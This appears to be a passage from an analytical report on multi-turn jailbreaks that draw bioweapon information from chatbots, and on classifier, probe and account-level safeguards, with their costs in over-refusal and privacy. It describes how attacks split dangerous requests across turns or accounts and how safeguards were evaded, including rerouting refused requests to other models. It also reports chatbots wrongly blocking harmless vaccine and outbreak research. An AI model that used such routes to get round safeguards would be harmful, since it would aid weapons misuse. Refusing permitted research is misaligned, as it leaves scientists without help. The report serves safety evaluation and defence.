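The developer could lower the threshold to 2, which would stop all five messages. It would also stop every other message that scores 2 or more, including many ordinary biology questions from students, doctors and researchers. If 200 of every 1,000 harmless biology messages score 3, the filter would wrongly block at least a fifth of them.

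Adding up the scores has limited value because harmless questions can also reach a high total. A student who asks twenty textbook questions that score 1 each reaches 20, which is more than the 15 in the example. A safeguard has to judge what the messages mean together, which a running total can't measure.

OpenAI describes the same problem in its own products. *Our commitment to community safety* notes that one message may seem harmless while the pattern within a long conversation or across several conversations is more worrying.

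*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from outside biology. People trying to get remote jobs under false identities asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions. These are ordinary requests, and only someone who could look at many of them together could see the fraud. Brown and colleagues argue that safeguards should therefore keep a record of each user's past requests and the replies.

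They also say misuse is impossible to detect from individual prompts, which is too strong as a general rule. For their tests they kept only questions that a safety-trained Claude model refused, so a model can detect some misuse from a single message. Their argument holds for requests that are dangerous only in combination.

A safeguard that reads the whole conversation can still score it wrongly. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should, the classifier has usually underestimated how serious that content is.

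### The chat model can see the earlier turns

The threshold example describes a filter separate from the chat model. The model has the whole conversation in its context, so if it answers a question in the fifth turn that it would have refused in the first, missing information can't explain the failure.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first, then break its rules after many messages over a long period. Five turns is short by comparison, so this may not be the weakness Cisco found. OpenAI didn't explain what causes the decline.

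There are at least four possible causes, and all of them could apply at once. Developers may train refusals mostly on single requests. Models may tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. They may also reason too little about the purpose of a conversation. Finally, a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail.

### Refusal training on single requests

According to *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), safety training concentrates on single exchanges. The intent behind a harmful request is usually plain in a single message, but less so when it emerges over several turns. A model trained mainly on single requests gets little practice with these harder cases.

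Guo and colleagues tested a different kind of training, in which one language model plays the attacker and another plays the chatbot for up to five turns. At a given turn, the method takes two possible replies, continues the conversation from each, and scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness. The chatbot then learns to prefer the reply that led to the better ending, so training can penalize a reply that looks harmless if it leads to a bad ending.

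They trained two small open-weight models this way and compared the results with those of MART, an earlier method that they say uses only single exchanges. Lower figures indicate safer models.

| Test | Model | Before | After MART | After MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks | Zephyr-7B-Beta | 74.5% | 48.5% | 23.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.5% | 36.5% | 24.0% |
| Single requests | Zephyr-7B-Beta | 24.5% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
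| Single requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.5% | 15.0% | 10.4% |

Training on whole conversations cut multi-turn failures about twice as much as MART did, which supports the idea that single-request training is part of the problem. But MART also helped, so some of the improvement probably comes from more safety training of any kind. Using conversations also isn't enough by itself, because HARM, another method in the comparison, used them and did slightly worse than MART on the multi-turn attacks.

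The multi-turn test in the table used the same attacker that had helped to train the models, which could make them look more resistant than they are. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested Zephyr against two kinds of multi-turn attack that it had not seen in training. The attacks' success rates fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%, so the model's improved resistance was not limited to the attacker used in training.

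The effect on ordinary users is less clear. In the paper's results table, Zephyr's score for wrongly refusing harmless requests improves from 0.283 to 0.231, but the text reports a 5.62% increase in wrong refusals.

*MTSA* covers only two models from 2023, both far smaller than current commercial chatbots. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. Models trained for safety on single turns lost more than 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests. Multi-turn training improved results on single requests too.

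OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The work didn't cover biology, which OpenAI mentions only as a possible later use.

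Researchers have not settled whether a remedy needs multi-turn training examples. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a method that changes the training objective and uses only single requests and replies as training data.

Cisco calls vulnerability to multi-turn attacks "a structural property of the current frontier". The results for Zephyr and Llama are evidence against this claim if it means that developers can't do much about the vulnerability within the model. But both models still failed in almost a quarter of the multi-turn attacks after training.

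### Consistency with earlier replies

Language models learn to continue text, and their own earlier replies are part of the text they continue. After complying with or refusing one request, a model may therefore be more likely to do the same with the next.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this in three open-weight models. They put a series of questions to each model, recorded whether it refused each one, and added together two probabilities:

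persistence = P(refuses, given that it just refused) + P(complies, given that it just complied)

Persistence is the chance that a model refuses after refusing, plus the chance that it complies after complying. It equals 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. Persistence was 1.57 and 1.59 on two collections of requests that test refusals, while the equivalent figure for factual errors was about 1.12. In the first collection, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after complying. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

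Part of this effect may come from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that answers one question about insults will probably answer another, whatever came earlier in the conversation. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions. This may be because earlier replies matter less when the subject changes, or because the similarity of neighbouring questions had produced some of the effect.

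Experiments that change a model's earlier replies are better evidence of cause. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) altered a model's past replies in existing conversations and found that later results changed, even after accounting for text length. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave three models 48 tasks each, with and without their own earlier replies in the context. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in 5 cases only with them.

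Both experiments measured how well models perform tasks. Their results make it plausible that earlier replies also affect refusals, but a direct test would have to use requests that a model should decline.

Consistency can also make a chatbot safer. In the refusal tests, refusals persisted more strongly than compliance. If a chatbot starts by refusing, five turns in one conversation could be less risky than five separate chats.

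### Reasoning about the purpose of a conversation

A model may also fail because it answers the latest message without working out where the conversation is going. Reasoning mode could help. In Cisco's May test of Grok 4.1 Fast, turning it on roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks but cut the single-turn rate by less than a third. We would expect this difference if reasoning helps a model connect the turns.

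*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning made much less difference. The share of requests the models openly declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning had more effect on how one of the models, Qwen3-32B, refused than on how often it refused. With reasoning on, it gave fewer bare refusals and cited ethical grounds more often.

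In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple statistical test to predict whether each model would eventually refuse, using its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The test was 76% to 88% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They also stopped the reasoning a fifth of the way through and had the model write several final answers from that point. The answers to a given request nearly always agreed on whether to refuse.

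Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the decision changed, three of the four models became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, became more likely to refuse both. None of them became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues tested small models on single requests, which leave no earlier turns for the model to connect, so their results don't contradict Cisco's. But they suggest that Grok may instead have improved because reasoning made it refuse more requests of every kind. Cisco didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so its figures can't rule this out. Running harmless conversations about similar subjects with and without reasoning would show whether Grok became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more often.

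### More chances to fail

Longer conversations would produce more failures even if none of these weaknesses existed. If a model gives a forbidden answer to a single request with probability p, and five attempts are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden answer is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For Claude Opus 4.5, p was 2.19% in Cisco's May test. Its chance of refusing all five times is 0.9781⁵, or 89.5%, which leaves a 10.5% chance of at least one failure. The table applies the same formula to eight of the models.

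| Model | Single-turn rate | Five independent attempts | Measured multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 10.5% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 13.0% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.9% | 16.20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 21.6% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 63.2% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 74.6% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 87.5% | 7.89% |
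| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 87.6% | 88.30% |

For four of the models, the formula's result is within two percentage points of the measured rate. The calculation is only an illustration, so this closeness does not show that conversation adds only extra attempts.

The formula can overstate the success rate because it treats all requests as equally likely to succeed. Suppose a model always answers a third of the requests and never answers the rest. Its single-turn rate is 33%, and its rate after five attempts at each request is also 33%, but the formula gives 87%. Real models probably fall between these extremes, so the formula gives an upper limit for repeated, separate attempts at the same requests.

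*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the rate after 25 would have been practically 100%, so the formula can overstate the effect of repeated attempts. The tests used a Claude model from October 2024 and didn't involve chatbot conversations.

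Attempts within one conversation aren't independent. In the tests where models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying, the implied overall compliance rate is about 23%. Five independent requests at that rate would produce at least one compliant answer about 73% of the time. Under the measured pattern, the figure is only about 50%, because a conversation that starts with a refusal tends to continue with more refusals.

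Measured rates near or above the upper limit therefore suggest that something besides repetition contributed. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case, since its rate is almost twice its limit and the difference is larger than the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also exceeds its limit, but on cautious assumptions the difference is only slightly larger than the margin of error. Repetition can't explain Nova 2 Lite's result, since its rate fell in conversation.

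These estimates assume five attempts per attack, but Conley and Chang don't report how many turns an attack had. With ten attempts, the formula gives 24.3% for GPT-5.4, very close to the measured rate, but 19.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, far above the measured 11.16%. If attacks on both models had the same number of turns, repetition alone doesn't explain the difference between their success rates well.

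How Cisco counted attacks matters even more. Its multi-turn rate is a share of attacks. If Cisco counted each reply as a separate attack, repeated attempts alone wouldn't raise the rate, because each attempt would also add to the total. Any increase would then have to come from the conversation itself or from differences between the requests.

### The missing comparison

To separate repetition from the effects of conversation, Cisco would need to make five fresh, single attempts at the same request, each in a new chat. It could then compare three results for one set of requests, using the same grader throughout:

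- A, the share of requests that get a forbidden answer on one attempt,
- B, the share that get at least one forbidden answer in five fresh attempts,
- C, the share that get at least one in a five-turn conversation.

The effect of extra chances is B − A, and the effect of conversation is C − B.

If A were 5%, B 15% and C 25%, repetition would account for 10 points of the 20-point increase and conversation for the other 10. If B were 24% instead, repetition would account for 19 of the 20 points. Testers would need roughly 250 requests in each test for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 25%, or fewer if they compared the results request by request. Cisco could easily run that many, given the size of its May test.

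Conley and Chang report no such comparison and don't mention one in their plans for future work. They do propose repeating the most successful single-message techniques to separate lasting weaknesses from chance results.

Even this comparison wouldn't show why conversation had an effect. The tester can adapt to each reply, and the model's replies stay in its context, so either could contribute. Researchers could separate the two by running the same user messages with and without the model's earlier replies, as in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*.

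If most failures come from repeated attempts, it would help to lower the failure rate on single requests and to notice users who keep trying. If the model's earlier replies cause most of them, developers could train it to depart from those replies when a conversation turns dangerous.

### Which safeguard failed

Cisco's May test mainly measured the models' own refusals. It shows that models can give forbidden answers even when the earlier turns are in their context, but it provides almost no evidence about filters like the one in the threshold example.

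Less is known about the July finding. The Next Web reports that Cisco's researchers got around the chatbots' "safety guardrails", which could mean refusal training, classifiers or both. If the researchers tested the models without added classifiers, the finding concerns refusal training, as the May finding does.

If they used the finished chatbots, the answers also got past any classifier that could have blocked them. A classifier might have checked only the latest message or reply, as in the threshold example. It might have checked the whole conversation but underestimated the danger. Or it might have worked as intended, because the answers contained nothing the developer had told it to block.

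## Safeguards that judge the conversation and the account

Since 2025, AI companies have added safeguards that consider more than one message. Some classifiers now evaluate each reply together with the conversation that led to it, and some monitoring systems look for patterns in everything a user has done. These safeguards can catch misuse that no single message reveals, but they also block some harmless research and need more access to what users write.

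### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that work alongside Claude. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply while Claude is writing it. Anthropic trains both on many sample requests and replies that Claude writes based on a "constitution", a list of what to allow and what to block. The list allows help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making banned chemical weapons. When attackers find a new method, Anthropic can revise the list and retrain the classifiers.

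Anthropic first tested a strict prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in the test. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

Anthropic then tested a more lenient version of the classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated attacks against Claude. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

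Those 10,000 attacks were fixed in advance, and people who could adapt their attacks did better. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days. By the end, four participants had answers to all eight, one of them through a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question had spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours.

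The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have fixed them as soon as it noticed an attack.

### Reading both sides of the exchange

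The two classifiers shared a weakness because each judged only one side of the exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get Claude to write replies that looked harmless unless read alongside the request.

Cunningham and colleagues' solution is an exchange classifier, which first checks the user's message. As Claude writes its reply, the classifier checks the text so far every few tokens in its "full conversational context", which makes it a conversation-level safeguard. The system cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to check Claude's replies.

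To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run and passes on roughly 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the two together is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

Oversensitivity is acceptable in the small classifier because its flags only lead to a second check. The user notices nothing unless the large classifier confirms the flag.

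The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers Claude has already computed while writing. At each token t, the probe calculates a score:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is a list of numbers describing the activity in all of Claude's layers, W is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. A high score suggests harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized Google model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

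Training a probe is harder than running one because each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the reply before it is finished. An exchange that becomes dangerous near the end may begin just like a harmless one. If training penalized the probe for rating that beginning as safe, it would learn to flag harmless exchanges that begin the same way.

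Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not set off the alarm. They then made the training concentrate on the places where the averaged score, z̄, was highest, by giving each place the weight

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄) over the whole exchange)

Suppose an exchange had only two such places, with averaged scores of −2 and 3. Their weights would be about 0.7% and 99.3%, so the harmless-looking place would hardly affect the training. The probe can then rate a conversation's opening as safe and still react when the subject turns dangerous, which helps against an attacker who approaches a forbidden subject gradually.

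In the finished system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. By contrast, OpenAI's checks on messages and on replies in GPT-5.6 seem to miss many of the same examples.

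### Cost, refusals and outside testing

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
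|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude.

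The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the final one. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The probe may be the reason, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers.

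The evidence on resistance to attack is encouraging but limited, because the testers found so few serious attacks. If the older pair and the final system were equally hard to beat, a difference at least this favourable to the final system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The testers found 8 serious attacks in 993,000 attempts against the three newer systems combined, and a result that good would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models in these tests, and some tests used different questions and rewards.

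In roughly 1,736 hours of work, the paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system. They didn't find one for the version with two exchange classifiers either, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A result from paid testers therefore doesn't show how well a system would withstand the best attackers.

Some attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% in normal use but 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of attack. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive unreliable advice, although the gap between the two attack scores suggests that other attacks could lower accuracy less.

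### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI applied its High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice. It activated the safeguards associated with that rating and has since developed them into the layered system around GPT-5.6.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a first check that takes little computing power, followed by a second that takes more. OpenAI's first check detects whether the text is about biology at all, while Anthropic's is a probe that detects signs of an attempt to get forbidden content. OpenAI's check sends a lot of ordinary science to the slower second model, which uses computing power but doesn't block anyone. It is weakest on text that doesn't look like biology. Anthropic's probe doesn't have that restriction, but an attempt to get forbidden content is harder to identify than a topic.

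OpenAI trained the next model, GPT-6 Astra, to adjust its own behaviour for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could therefore get different answers to the same question because of what they had done before. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Biology may not show a similar gain, as Sol already did much better there in a different test.

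Google's equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets a "critical capability level" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and calls for stronger safeguards as a model approaches it. The framework contains no test results and does not specify what kind of classifier should protect Gemini.

Checking Cisco's July finding against the companies' own tests would require the success rate of multi-turn attacks involving biology. Cunningham and colleagues measure serious attacks per thousand attempts and hours of work, combining four kinds of weapon. OpenAI's biology scores for GPT-5.6 are shares of requests or test examples. OpenAI's statement about Astra and longer exchanges is more relevant but covers jailbreaks in general.

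### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, covers two years of government testing. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers that were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

The attacks took very different amounts of work, however. The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes and an already public attack for the earlier model, but more than 7 hours and a new attack for the later one.

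Biology is also much better protected than other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that a universal jailbreak on the same model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Protection also varies by developer, with some recent models taking around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around 5 hours.

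Davies attributes the progress to investment in safeguards, since smarter models are not automatically much safer. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found with HarmBench in 2024 that more capable models resisted jailbreaks no better than weaker ones. A company therefore can't assume that its next model will fix the problem without further work on safeguards.

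Davies calls hours of work "a pretty rough metric". The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours compares only two models, and much of it may depend on whether a ready-made attack existed. The institute's testers can also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. In their work with OpenAI, they could switch off some protections and read the reasoning of the company's safety monitor, which helped them find weaknesses faster, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer.

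### Seven hours or five turns

Seven hours and five turns could describe the same attack, because an expert might need seven hours to find a method that then works in a five-turn conversation. The institute measured preparation time, while the five-turn figure in the press reports about Cisco describes only the length of the conversation.

Cisco's researchers may also have had an easier goal than the institute, which looked for methods that work across many dangerous requests and give accurate answers. According to the July reports, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave "information about biological weapons", which could mean one answer each. The institute found that safeguard coverage is uneven even within a single subject, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

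The five-turn result also depends on which Claude model Cisco tested. Anthropic puts its strictest biological classifiers on its most capable models, and older or smaller versions of Claude have lighter protection. If Cisco tested one of those, the result would be weak evidence about the strictest classifiers.

Once an attack becomes public, other people can copy in minutes what took the first attacker hours to prepare. Safety then depends more on how quickly the company notices and fixes the weakness than on the original preparation time.

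The UK AI Security Institute's announcements up to late October 2026 don't highlight a newer figure for how many hours a biology jailbreak takes. The closest figure is from Cunningham and colleagues, whose testers needed 30 hours to find the one serious attack on the final system. That attack was not a universal jailbreak, so the figure isn't comparable with the institute's 7 hours. Automation may also make such figures less useful, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

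### Anthropic's review of suspicious accounts

Classifiers can miss a project that a user spreads over many conversations. The clearest examples in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) concern conventional weapons. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets split its work across several sessions, so that no single session showed its purpose. A buyer for Russian customers sent requests for price quotes and supplier details that each looked mundane. Anthropic found the purpose only by looking at the activity as a whole.

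The company also describes five biological cases and believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before. All five involved people who used Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

| Case | What the classifiers did | What Anthropic learned from the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research on a virus | Blocked the request | The request came through a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models |
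| Several weeks of work on another virus | Kept the work off the stronger models | The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on a third kind of virus | Let it through | One account was reselling access to more than a dozen customers |
| A collection of natural toxins and a system for designing new ones | Let most of it through | The work had a medical goal but belonged to a state-supported programme |
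| The redesign of several toxins | Let most of it through | The researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people intended harm. They were working scientists, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its location rules, so the bans aren't evidence that the research was dangerous.

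The classifiers worked as Anthropic intended in the toxin cases. They are meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were experts working on new substances. A stricter classifier would also have blocked people doing similar work for purely medical reasons. In such cases, who the user is and what else they have done may be more informative than the conversation.

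Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible harmful uses. Anthropic doesn't say how many had possible harmful uses or connect the five cases to the search. The figure of 35 therefore shows how much legitimate work an investigator has to sort through and isn't a count of weapons projects.

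The cases also show how account-level review can fail. When a reseller puts a dozen customers through one account, a monitor sees their unrelated questions mixed together and may have trouble picking out a single customer's work. The platform in the first case also used a service with zero data retention, which means the AI provider doesn't keep customers' conversations, so there was less to review.

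Banning accounts gives only temporary protection. The platform's operator returned within days and was soon using new identities. The operator then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic's safeguards had made Claude harder to use but could not stop the research.

Outsiders can't check most of this account because Anthropic chose the cases and withheld the details. The company also uses the cases to argue for collecting more information about its users. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the public to know that powerful models undergo review for national security risks, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). A government reviewer with access to the evidence could test a company's claims.

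### Harmless work that gets blocked

Even an accurate classifier will stop many harmless conversations if it checks enough of them. If users have a million harmless conversations about biology and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, it stops 10,000.

Suppose there are also 100 dangerous conversations, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It has then flagged 10,095 conversations, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are dangerous. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.05%, there would be 500 false alarms, and about 1 flag in 6 would be correct. Staff would then waste much less effort investigating flagged accounts.

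The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final system is a share of all conversations, including those about cooking or computer code. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and all the refusals were among them, the system would refuse 5% of biology conversations. The share wrongly refused is probably lower, since some refusals will concern chemistry or nuclear weapons and some will be correct. But a biologist is still likely to get far more false alarms than the average user.

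Refusals during an emergency can be especially harmful. The Next Web reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak, but the report doesn't give the number of refusals or show whether they delayed the response. The unnamed outbreak was probably the one on a Dutch cruise ship in 2026, which CIDRAP's *International public health response helped contain Andes hantavirus outbreak* describes.

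It is also unclear how the CDC staff had access to Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reported that the CDC's parent department began disabling its employees' access in early March 2026, after President Trump declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the refusals came later, the researchers must have reached Claude in some other way. The story may still be true, but The Next Web's brief account is weak evidence on its own.

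An anonymous user described a similar refusal in May 2026. According to pell's *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, Claude Opus 4.7 paused a chat after a general question about developing a hantavirus vaccine. The on-screen notice said that the filters sometimes stop safe chats and gave the option to continue with an older model. A vaccine researcher who switched would be working with a less capable assistant.

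Anthropic has since widened its restrictions. Its tests of its 2025 models showed that the models could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research, so the safeguards mainly targeted novices. The company can no longer rule out such help from its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with limits on a wide range of biology questions whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

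### Access for vetted scientists

Trusted access is meant to return some of these abilities to the scientists who need them. Anthropic now considers it the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities, because classifiers can't reliably identify an expert's purpose. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was withholding protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model. OpenAI runs a similar programme for institutions that pass its vetting.

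The idea is spreading beyond chatbots. Owens describes a RAND report with nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests different levels of access to biological data, so that legitimate scientists could still use the datasets with the most potential for misuse. Guerra acknowledges the value of the open sharing now normal in biology. Limits on public data could slow research.

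Vetting requires more than checking that someone works at a real laboratory. The researcher in Anthropic's second case worked at one, and apparently so did others in the report. A company would also have to judge the institution's other work and the purpose of the project. These checks take time, which is scarce during an outbreak, and they favour large institutions over small laboratories and independent scientists.

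### What monitoring costs in privacy

Account-level safeguards work only if a company keeps a record of what users have done. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data to identify misuse, and needs information about accounts and institutions to confirm that users are legitimate. According to its September report, investigators saw unpublished research plans, draft grant applications and progress reports in such records, and researchers had inadvertently disclosed secrets.

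Most people whose records a company reviews will be innocent. If a service has 10 million users and its monitoring wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, its staff or automated systems will examine the conversations of 10,000 innocent people. Some will have discussed their health or confidential work. Users who know this may avoid asking legitimate questions about disease.

Zero data retention protects customers who handle confidential information, such as hospitals and law firms. It also hides misuse, as Anthropic's first case shows. A company could reduce the conflict by keeping only the conversations a classifier flags, and only for a limited time. But it would then lose the harmless-looking messages that reveal misuse only when read together, which are the main reason for reviewing accounts.

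### Models that anyone can download

None of these systems protects an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, because the developer can't see the conversations or make the user run a classifier. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

The best open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025, according to the institute's summary of outside data. Strong safeguards on closed models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but the delay is useful only if governments and health services prepare during it.

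Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain material from its training data. In October 2026 the institute reported testing this on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could sometimes undo it.
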